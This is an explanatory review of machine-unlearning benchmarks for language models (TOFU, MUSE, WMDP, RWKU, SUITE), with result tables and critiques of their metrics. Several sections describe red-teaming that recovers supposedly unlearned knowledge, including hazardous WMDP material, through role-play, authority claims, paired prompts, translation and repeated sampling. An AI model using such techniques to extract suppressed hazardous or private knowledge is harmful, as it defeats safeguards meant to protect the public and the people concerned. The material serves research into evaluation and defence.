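An AUC of 0.02 gives (0.02 − 0.47)/0.47, or −96%, which means that the forget set still looks very familiar to the model. An AUC of 0.94 gives +100%, which means that the forget set looks suspiciously unfamiliar, and this also reveals that the model was trained on it. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and +5%.

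These are the results for news, with the ROUGE scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |
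| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

The last two methods start by training a copy of the model further on the forget set. The task-vector method subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. "Who's Harry Potter", named after the 2023 paper that introduced it, lowers the probability of words that this training made more likely.

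No method came close to the reference model on all four measures. Gradient ascent had the least privacy leakage, but it destroyed the model, which scored zero on both the forget and retain sets. After NPO with retain-set training, the model could hardly reproduce any of the articles but still answered questions about them much better than the reference model did, which is why recitation and knowledge need separate tests. The task-vector method changed almost nothing on this test, although the paper's introduction lists it among the most effective at removing memorised material.

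The stopping rule for unlearning also affects the last column. For the methods based on gradient ascent and NPO, Lee and colleagues stopped after the first pass at which retained knowledge fell below the reference model's level, or after ten passes if it never did. A method whose retained knowledge falls gradually will therefore always finish slightly below the reference model. The losses in the table are too large to result from this rule, but a gentler method might have scored better one pass earlier.

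Fine-tuning had made the original model recite the novels almost perfectly, with a verbatim score of 99.8, compared with 14.3 for the reference model. The "Who's Harry Potter" method lowered the verbatim score to 18.0, but the model's score for knowledge of the books fell only slightly, from 59.4 to 55.7. The reference model scored 28.9 for knowledge.

MUSE has two more criteria, for larger forget sets and for repeated requests. A 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues still lists it among the representative benchmarks for copyright and privacy. But in *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues complain that MUSE's disparate measures make the overall trade-off hard to see. They instead use one score for the forget set and one for the retain set, each calculated from the same three measures. This makes methods easier to rank, but a combined score could hide a result like NPO's, where the method removes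 the text but leaves the knowledge.

### Chance level as the target

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system. A model picks up such knowledge from many scientific papers and web pages during its main training, so nobody could build a reference model. They instead set a target of about 25% accuracy, which a model that knows nothing about the subject should get by guessing among the four options in each question.

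The version of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) described here has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, which cost more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about topics that lead up to it, are closely related to it or form one component of it. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive. Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the private ones.

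The unlearning method does not see the questions. Li and colleagues supply biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set, and use text from Wikipedia as the retain set. Their own method, CUT, works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations at one layer for a text x, and h(x) those of the model during unlearning. For a topic such as "bioterrorism", CUT first computes a direction

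v = h₀("You are a novice at bioterrorism") − h₀("You are an expert at bioterrorism").

It then adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + c·v)‖² on the forget set, plus α · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set,

where c and α are settings. The first term pushes the model's processing of hazardous text towards that of a novice, and the second keeps its processing of ordinary text the same. Later papers use a revised version, RMU, which pushes towards a fixed random direction.

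For external utility, Li and colleagues used MMLU and MT-Bench, which grades a model's replies in conversation. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| Zephyr-7B after SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
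| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

CUT brought scores much closer to chance level than the earlier unlearning methods LLMU, SCRUB and SSD did, with less loss of general ability. With 1,520 questions, guessing gives a score within about two points of 25% in 95% of tests. The cybersecurity result for Zephyr-7B is therefore at chance, but both biology results are above it, so some knowledge remains.

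Chance level is an imperfect substitute for a reference model. The tester takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so even a broken model always gives an answer. A model that always picks "A" would also score about 25%, assuming the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. MMLU has four options too, so a collapsed model should score near 25% on both tests. MT-Bench also tests whether the model can still write a sensible reply, and LLMU's score of 1.00 suggests that it could not.

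The target may also be too low. A model trained on ordinary biology but nothing hazardous could probably rule out some wrong options and score above 25%, so forcing accuracy down to chance may remove legitimate knowledge. CUT did cause such damage. It preserved accuracy on college biology and computer science but greatly reduced it on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets on related subjects, but CUT worked better with unrelated text, which did not restore the forgotten knowledge. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

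Researchers still use much the same set-up. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested a new method on the biology and cybersecurity questions, again with Wikipedia text as the retain set and MMLU as the measure of utility. It treats lower WMDP accuracy as better. Cai and colleagues instead penalise distance from chance in either direction, by computing

|change in MMLU| + |biology accuracy − 0.25| + |cybersecurity accuracy − 0.25|.

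For RMU this gives 0.015 + 0.060 + 0.026 = 0.101, and a lower total is better. Using the distance from 25% is sounder, since a model that scores well below 25% must still recognise many correct answers to avoid them. However, comparing the three parts separately is safer than adding them, because a model that only guesses can get a better total than one that keeps its knowledge. The original model scored 0.581 on MMLU in the same experiment, so a model reduced to guessing on every test would get a total of 0.331, which is better than the 0.400 for SCRUB and the 0.577 for the original model.

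### Famous people, with no training text supplied

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) also tests knowledge from a model's main training, but its targets are people. Jin and colleagues took a ranking of famous people and chose the 200 with the most Wikipedia page views, because most models know a lot about them. They kept only questions that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered correctly.

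The unlearning method receives the original model and the person's name, usually with a short description. It gets no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues argue that supplying private text again could cause a second leak, and that a small retain set might not represent everything else the model knows. Because most existing methods need some text to work on, they had the original model write about the person and used its output as the forget set.

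Training on the model's own writing worked at least as well as training on real text. Gradient ascent reduced the overall score on the forget questions from 79.6 to about 42 with either the model's writing or the person's Wikipedia page. The score on related facts fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the model's writing and to 68.1 with the Wikipedia page. Jin and colleagues suggest that the larger drop occurs because Wikipedia pages contain a lot of information that has little to do with the person.

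The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the people to be forgotten. These are 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial questions designed to get around the unlearning. For example, the model may be told to play a historian, questioned in French, or given a description of the person and asked for the name. Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring facts. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

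For external utility, Jin and colleagues use MMLU, tests of reasoning and truthfulness, a general-knowledge quiz called TriviaQA and a measure of fluency. The following results are for Llama 3. They are averages over 100 people, each forgotten separately, and every column except MMLU and TriviaQA shows ROUGE-L recall:

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbouring facts | MMLU | TriviaQA |
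|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 53.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| Training on false facts | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 25.8 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 59.3 |

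After refusal training, the model declined most direct questions but could still fill in most of the blanks, so it had kept the knowledge. A benchmark with only direct questions would have ranked this method second. Prompting the model to act as if it did not know the person gave the lowest forget scores, but it does not change the weights.

The choice of utility test matters just as much. Every method lowered scores on neighbouring facts by 11 to 36 points, but none lowered MMLU scores by more than about two points. Training the model to prefer false facts about a person also halved its TriviaQA score, which suggests it had learned to make things up more generally.

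Some results depended on the model. Refusal training had almost no effect on Phi-3, a smaller model, whose overall forget score fell from 51.8 to 51.7. Gradient ascent began to break Llama 3 when Jin and colleagues used it to remove knowledge about 30 people at once.

RWKU treats a lower forget score as better but does not define how low the score should go. Zero is probably too low, because a model trained on nothing about Stephen King could still complete some of the sentences from context. In MUSE, the reference models scored about 30 on questions about text they had not been trained on. RWKU has no reference model, so the right score for it is unknown.

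### What invented facts gain and lose

The four benchmarks set different targets, so a good score on one cannot stand in for a good score on another:

| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the knowledge | Invented facts, added by fine-tuning | Real text, added by fine-tuning | Main training | Main training |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Target on the forget set | The reference model's truth ratios | The reference model's scores | 25% | As low as possible |
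| External utility | Real authors and world facts | None | MMLU, MT-Bench | MMLU, reasoning, truthfulness, TriviaQA, fluency |

The main advantage of invented facts is that researchers know exactly which text taught the model about each author and can make an accurate reference model in a short fine-tuning run. Maini and colleagues also considered obscure people a more realistic subject than famous ones, because they expected deletion requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents. They questioned what it would mean for a model to forget a former president. Jin and colleagues argued instead that a realistic test needs knowledge the model acquired in its main training.

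Both positions have some force. A private person who asks for deletion is more like a TOFU author than like Stephen King. But models learn about TOFU authors in an unusual way. Fine-tuning shows the model the same 20 answers five times each, in fixed wording, at the very end of its training. In ordinary training, a fact may appear in many documents and wordings, mixed with other facts and followed by much more training. Recently fine-tuned facts may therefore be easier to remove, and a method could succeed on TOFU largely by reversing the fine-tuning. MUSE uses real text but has the same weakness.

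The first results do not show how much the origin of the facts matters. The simple methods failed on TOFU even with only two authors to forget, so fine-tuned facts were not easy to remove by TOFU's strict standard. Those failures cannot be fairly compared with the scores on WMDP or RWKU, because the models, questions and targets all differ. A fair test has to vary the origin of the facts and keep everything else the same. Later benchmarks made that comparison, including DUAL, which Xu and colleagues list in their survey, and PULSE, which is for models that read images.

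## 2024 to 2026: what the forget and retain questions left out

A benchmark can include only a small sample of the questions people might ask a model. If a method works on that sample but fails on slightly different questions, its score is misleading. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens easily and called existing language-model benchmarks "weak measures of progress".

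Thaker and colleagues examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of questions for forgotten and retained material. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. They then made small changes to the questions, keeping them in English and on each benchmark's subject, and avoided anything designed to defeat the unlearning. A method that fails on such mild changes is unlikely to withstand a determined attacker.

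### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Each TOFU question is about a single author. Thaker and colleagues combined two questions into one prompt, the first about an author in the forget set and the second about one in the retain set. In their example, a reference model failed to name the first author and correctly named the second, which is the ideal result. TOFU's refusal-training baseline answered neither question. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect prompts about the forget set and scrambles the model's internal representation of them. The classifier did not flag the combined prompt, and the model named both authors.

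The researchers repeated the test with the largest forget set, scoring only the answers about retained authors. Refusal training and ECO did well when the retained question stood alone but much worse when it shared a prompt with a forgotten one, usually because the model refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent scored lower on single questions, but pairing hardly changed its score. This suggests that the paired format is not too hard in itself, and that the other two methods react to a type of prompt.

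For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues changed the multiple-choice questions from MMLU that measure retained knowledge, replacing a wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's biology documents. They dropped questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right. The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, the revised version of WMDP's own method, accuracy across MMLU fell by 28 points to near guessing level. A variant of RMU with added adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category.

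Thaker and colleagues agree that all tests of language models are sensitive to wording, but the original model serves as a control. The same change improved the original model's performance and ruined that of the unlearned models, so the unlearning must have caused the sensitivity.

### Methods fitted to the test questions

Almost every question-answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a simple filter that searches the question and the model's answer for the forgotten authors' names and replaces the answer with an apology if it finds one. It blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of those in the largest, missing one pair that gave only a surname. It never blocked a question about a retained author.

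The filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloaded the model would still have all the information. It also fails TOFU's formal standard, because a reference model does not answer with a fixed apology. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the simple accuracy figures than against TOFU's comparison with a reference model.

In a more accidental case, the first version of the ECO paper trained the classifier on test questions instead of on the documents that WMDP supplies for unlearning. The testing software put a heading with the subject's name above each question. Many of the retained subjects had "college" in their names, as in "college biology", but none of the hazardous ones did, and the classifier had learned to look for that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the heading, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

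They also built a classifier of their own. Training it on WMDP's documents did not work, since scientific articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half:

| | Biology (hazardous) | Cybersecurity (hazardous) | Virology (retained) | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
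| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Classifier, held-out questions | 31.7 | 39.8 | 49.4 | 54.1 |

The classifier matched RMU on biology and did far less damage to virology, but it was much weaker on cybersecurity. Such a filter could help a company that controls access to its model and has realistic examples of user questions. Its benchmark score depends heavily on having seen questions in the same format.

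Thaker and colleagues partly blame vague targets for this kind of fitting. TOFU specifies the exact text to forget, whereas WMDP's documents may not have been in the model's training data and RWKU supplies no documents. Without a defined forget set, nobody can say how much a model should still know about neighbouring subjects. RMU's virology score might reflect only collateral damage, or it might partly reflect the removal of hazardous knowledge. In RWKU, the facts about the person and the neighbouring facts may overlap so much that no method can score well on both. When the target is vague, the test questions become the only working definition of the task, and developers fit their methods to them.

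Based on these failures, Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers include several question formats, keep some of them hidden from developers, and add questions that depend on both the forget and retain sets. Designers should also specify the data to forget, ideally data added by fine-tuning, so that training a reference model is practical. Thaker and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and call the suppression of a whole topic "censorship" or "alignment". They also want more work on methods with mathematical guarantees, because they doubt that any list of questions can be complete enough where privacy is at stake.

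### Facts that appear in both sets

The forget and retain sets can also overlap in content. If a newspaper withdraws an article that includes the date the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland, but a retained article includes the same date, a reference model will still be able to give it. The unlearned model should be able to as well, so a test should not count the correct answer as a failure. The DUSK benchmark tests unlearning on documents that share facts in this way.

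Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured how common the problem is in MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter novels. Their system, LUCID, generates test questions in three steps:

1. A program converts the forget and retain texts into *knowledge graphs*, which are networks of simple facts. Each fact consists of two entities and a relation, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School).
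2. LUCID deletes every fact from the forget graph that also appears, in exactly the same form, in the retain graph.
3. A language model receives each remaining fact with its source passage and writes about four questions on it.

The results for MUSE were these:

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget text | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Facts also found in the retain text | 7,851 (31.7%) | 13,869 (33.7%) |
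| Forget-text facts covered by MUSE's questions | 193 (0.8%) | 2,922 (7.1%) |
| Covered facts left after removing shared ones | 102 | 473 |
| Questions generated by LUCID | 69,609 | 111,855 |

MUSE's questions covered very little of the text, even by the loose standard of Jiang and colleagues, who counted a fact as covered whenever the questions mentioned both of its entities. In the books part, 84% of the covered facts also appeared in the retain set, which is a fan encyclopedia about the same novels.

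To see how the overlap affects scores, Jiang and colleagues also generated news questions without removing the shared facts. They counted an answer as remembered if it contained every word of the correct one. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, 13,298 of 126,224 answers (10.5%) counted as remembered. With the shared facts removed, 3,702 of 69,609 did (5.3%), so the overlap roughly doubled the apparent failure rate. In one passage, they conclude that overlap makes unlearning look more effective, but their figures do not support this.

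The paper also reports finding about a thousand times as many remembered answers as MUSE did, mostly because it asked hundreds of times as many questions. Before unlearning, the model remembered 33 of MUSE's 100 news answers and 4,688 (about 7%) of LUCID's 69,609. The change after unlearning is more informative: gradient ascent with a KL penalty reduced the 4,688 cases by 21%, and NPO with retain-set training reduced them by 5%. The comparison doesn't include a reference model that never saw the articles, so it is unclear how many of the remaining answers such a model could also have given.

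LUCID's automatic steps also introduce errors. In a manual check of 100 passages from each part, 76% of the facts extracted from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate. Exact matching misses a shared fact when the two texts express it differently, so the real overlap may be larger than a third.

### Retain questions graded by their distance from the target

LUCID improves the forget questions but does not test retained knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark that does both. It covers four topics that models learned in their main training: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

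Each topic has 25 facts to forget. One is that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and SUITE approaches it in three ways. A direct question names the shuttle and asks for the time. A reverse question gives the time and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question avoids the name and refers to the disaster of January 1986. Each question comes in 15 wordings, which makes about 45 per fact. The score is based on the worst case:

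facts still known = (facts that at least one wording brings out) / (all facts to forget).

The retain questions fall into tiers numbered from 0 to 15 by their distance from the topic. Tier 0 covers other facts about the same thing, such as the year of Challenger's first flight. Higher tiers cover the Columbia shuttle, then other accidents and space missions. A *same-form* set copies the structure of the forget questions but asks about something unrelated, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. A *same-words* set uses words from the topic in another context, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.

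To find out how much the questions matter, Peleg and colleagues used each method to make a Llama model with three billion parameters forget the Challenger disaster. They trained it only on direct questions and related retain questions, as an earlier benchmark called LKF does. They then scored the same models twice. The older scoring used direct forget questions and retain questions from the training data, and the second scoring used SUITE. All figures are percentages of facts or questions that the model answered correctly:

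| Method | Forget: direct only (older) | Forget: worst case (SUITE) | Retain: tiers 1–5, training questions (older) | Retain: tiers 1–5, new questions (SUITE) | Retain: tier 0 (SUITE) | Retain: same form (SUITE) | Retain: same words (SUITE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44 | 36 | 70 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
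| NPO | 16 | 96 | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0 | 36 | 70 |

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to refuse forget questions while keeping its outputs on retain questions close to the original model's. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own improved version of JensUn.

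Every method looked worse at forgetting under SUITE, though by very different amounts. After unlearning with RMU, one fact in 25 could still be recovered with direct questions, and all of them could be recovered in the worst case. NPO and PDU failed mainly on reverse questions. RMU also failed on indirect questions, and direct and indirect questions together recovered 80% of the facts.

Measuring retained accuracy on training questions can show a large gain even when the model has lost knowledge. Under the older scoring, NPO appeared to raise the model's knowledge of related subjects from 27.7% to 76.5%, but the model had learned the answers to the retain questions used in training. On new questions from the same tiers, it scored 20.8%, compared with 36.0% for the original model.

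All the methods did badly on tier 0, where the original model scored 44% and four of the six unlearned models scored zero. Unlearning had removed knowledge of the shuttle along with the disaster. RMU malfunctioned wherever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, but not where it was in lower case. Thaker and colleagues triggered a similar collapse with "SARS-CoV-2", and both results suggest that RMU responds to particular words more than to the facts.

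Peleg and colleagues then trained the models on SUITE's own training questions, which are separate from the test questions and include reverse questions and every type of retain question. The share of facts still known in the worst case fell from 96% to 12% for NPO, from 92% to 36% for PDU and from 16% to 4% for gradient difference. JensUn and JensUn++ reached zero, while RMU stayed at 100%. The average retain score rose for every method except NPO, which fell by one point. Much of the methods' apparent weakness had come from narrow training data, so a comparison is fair only if every method has the same data.

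The worst-case score is strict, and it has no reference model to show what a good result would be. Only two space shuttles were lost in flight, so a model that had never read about the Challenger disaster might still guess the answer to a reverse question. If it had a 5% chance of guessing a fact correctly on each of 45 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to answer similar questions alike. Even so, a worst-case score above zero does not prove that the original knowledge remains. The very low scores of JensUn and JensUn++ are easier to interpret, although refusals can hide surviving knowledge.

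SUITE may also be biased because the group that designed it proposed the best-performing method. The group tuned every method on the Challenger topic. With 25 facts, each fact changes the forget score by four points.

### The same facts under pressure

SUITE varies the content of its questions more than how they are asked. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested persistent attempts to get an answer. Microsoft Research presented the study to a wider audience in November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

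They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU's invented authors and applied six unlearning methods. Four change the weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible false answers. The other two leave the weights alone and add something to the prompt. SPUL adds a set of learned numbers, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer to the forget-set question. Gupta and colleagues first calculated Forget Quality, TOFU's measure of how closely a model resembles the reference model. They then attacked the four weight-changing methods on the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors:

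| Method | Forget Quality, 1% of authors | 5% | 10% | Recovery rate, 1% of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |

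A second language model wrote eight kinds of attack prompts and revised those that failed. Some gave the tested model a role to play or claimed special authority, and others rephrased the question or asked the model to complete a text. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Claims of authority and similar instructions worked best, with recovery rates of 82.5% to 90%, but plain requests for a factual answer worked nearly as well, at 77.5% to 82.5%. Multiple-choice prompts worked worst.

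SimNPO had an almost perfect Forget Quality, but its recovery rate was only 13 points below that of a model with no unlearning. Some recovered answers leave little doubt that the knowledge had survived. For example, one model unlearned with NPO repeated, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced the author's writing.

The recovery rates are less certain. The judge's scores closely followed the number of words that a response shared with the correct answer, and a wrong answer can share many of them. One model gave two wrong occupations for an author's parents, and the judge scored the response 0.739. When one of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, the judge was right about seven, wrongly counted two as recoveries and missed one recovery. Some facts are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a model correctly said that an author called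 Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

The published rates include no comparison with a reference model trained without the two authors, which would have shown how many "recoveries" come from guesses and shared wording. If the reference model's rate were 70%, the unlearned models would be close to ideal, and if it were 20%, they would have failed badly. The gap between 72.8% and 87.5% is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

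The study used a single small model and two invented authors. That is enough to show that a high Forget Quality does not guarantee that the facts are hard to extract, but not to estimate how often the same would happen with larger models, or with real people who appear in many of a model's training documents.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 responses, or about 3%, counted as leaks, but this test used word overlap alone. It found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, where a correct answer would have shared almost no words with the English answer if the models replied in the language of the question.

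By contrast, such attacks had little effect in SUITE's tests. Peleg and colleagues trained models on SUITE's questions to forget all four topics in turn, then added role-play, other manipulative prompts and questions in French and Spanish to the evaluation. The share of facts still known rose by two points at most. Their worst-case score already included many wordings, which left less for the attacks to find. The models had also been trained on a wider range of questions, which is another possible explanation. The two studies use different facts and judges, so they do not show which explanation matters more.

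The answer format can also hide knowledge. In *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported on an Anthropic study that tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Some of the models scored close to WMDP's target of 25% when they had to choose a letter. When the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

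Test results also depend on how many times the tester asks each question. Many benchmarks record only the model's most likely answer, whereas deployed chatbots usually choose among likely words at random. *Leak@k* measures the chance that information the model was meant to forget appears in at least one of k such responses. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, information that seemed absent from the most likely answer repeatedly appeared in the random samples.

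### When a narrower target is enough

Neither the WMDP paper nor the TOFU paper promised to cover all these cases. Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", and the TOFU paper says its framework leaves out some scenarios. Thaker and colleagues quote both warnings and object mainly to the papers that ignore them, including several that tested their methods only on WMDP.

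A limited target can be reasonable. A company may only want its chatbot to stop answering direct questions about a person, in which case reverse questions and elaborate prompts fall outside the test. Thaker and colleagues would accept such a target if the researchers stated it. They ask each paper to specify what kinds of question it assumes, whether outsiders can download the model, retrain it or see its probabilities, and whether they still have access to earlier versions. Readers could then compare methods with the same target.

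The stated limits also have to be realistic. Thaker and colleagues point out that a developer can more easily restrict access to a model's weights than restrict what people ask. Users of a public chatbot will mention two people in one message or ask a question backwards without meaning any harm.

Damage to retained knowledge also still matters when the forget target is narrow. A developer who wants to block only direct questions about the Challenger disaster still needs the model to know when the shuttle first flew. Four of the six methods removed every such fact the model had been able to recall, and the older scoring with direct questions did not reveal this loss.

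## 2025 to 2026: tests of the metrics themselves

Even with well-chosen questions, a score can mislead if its formula measures something other than knowledge. For instance, a model can get a fair ROUGE score on TOFU by repeating words from the question. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics on models whose training they had controlled, so they knew what each score should show.

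TOFU, MUSE and WMDP each had their own code, and few researchers had carried methods or metrics from one to another. RMU existed only for WMDP, for example, and NPO had different versions for TOFU and MUSE. Dorna and colleagues put the three benchmarks, 13 unlearning methods and 16 evaluations into one code base, and released more than 450 trained models. They tested 12 metrics on a Llama model with one billion parameters, using TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 invented authors.

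Six of the metrics are versions of ROUGE, answer probability and the truth ratio, which Dorna and colleagues redefined so that a high value means the model prefers the true answer. Four are membership inference attacks. The other two measure memorisation token by token:

- *Exact memorisation* is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees all the correct tokens before them.
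- *Extraction strength* depends on how much of the answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

### Faithfulness: separating models that know from models that never did

A faithful metric gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that never had it. Dorna and colleagues tested this in four steps:

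1. They trained 30 models on text that included the facts about the 20 authors. Some saw the original questions and answers, some saw paraphrased answers, and some saw biographies.
2. They trained another 30 models without those facts. Some of these saw false answers to the same questions or biographies of real celebrities, so that a metric could not succeed by detecting the style of the text.
3. They computed the metric for all 60 models and compared every model in the first group with every model in the second, which makes 900 pairs. Faithfulness is the share of pairs in which the model with the knowledge scores higher. Guessing would give 0.5.
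4. They chose the cut-off score that best separated the two groups, for use in the next test.

ROUGE had a faithfulness of 0.79, so it ordered about 710 of the 900 pairs correctly. The truth ratio did best, at 0.95.

None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning. A metric may easily distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that readily outputs it, yet fail on a model that retains the fact but has learned not to output it.

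### Robustness: recovery tests by further training and compression

Recovery tests check whether a model still holds knowledge that it appears to have unlearned. As with relearning time for image classifiers, a model that has really lost the facts should relearn them no faster than a reference model does. Compression should not bring the facts back, because it adds no information, but it can undo weak unlearning. *Quantization*, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits, and the rounding may erase a small change that unlearning made.

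Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 unlearned models from eight methods. For each metric they kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and whose score fell on the "unlearned" side of the cut-off. They then trained the models for one pass on the forget set, or, in a separate test, compressed them to four bits per weight. The two robustness scores are

R = min(1, rise in the reference model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score), and

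Q = min(1, score before compression / score after compression).

(The paper prints the second fraction upside down, but its explanation fits this version.) Suppose one pass of training raises a reference model's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and an unlearned model's from 0.10 to 0.60. Then R = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The unlearned model recovered the facts much faster than the reference model learned them, so its score of 0.10 before this training overstated how much it had forgotten.

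The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q. An ordinary average would reward a metric that always returned the same number, because its output would be perfectly stable.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the test with 20 metrics, a new set of 150 unlearned models and different robustness formulas. The last column gives their overall scores for some of the same metrics:

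| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression (Q) | Further training (R) | Overall | Overall in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
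| Min-K% attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Min-K%++ attack | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

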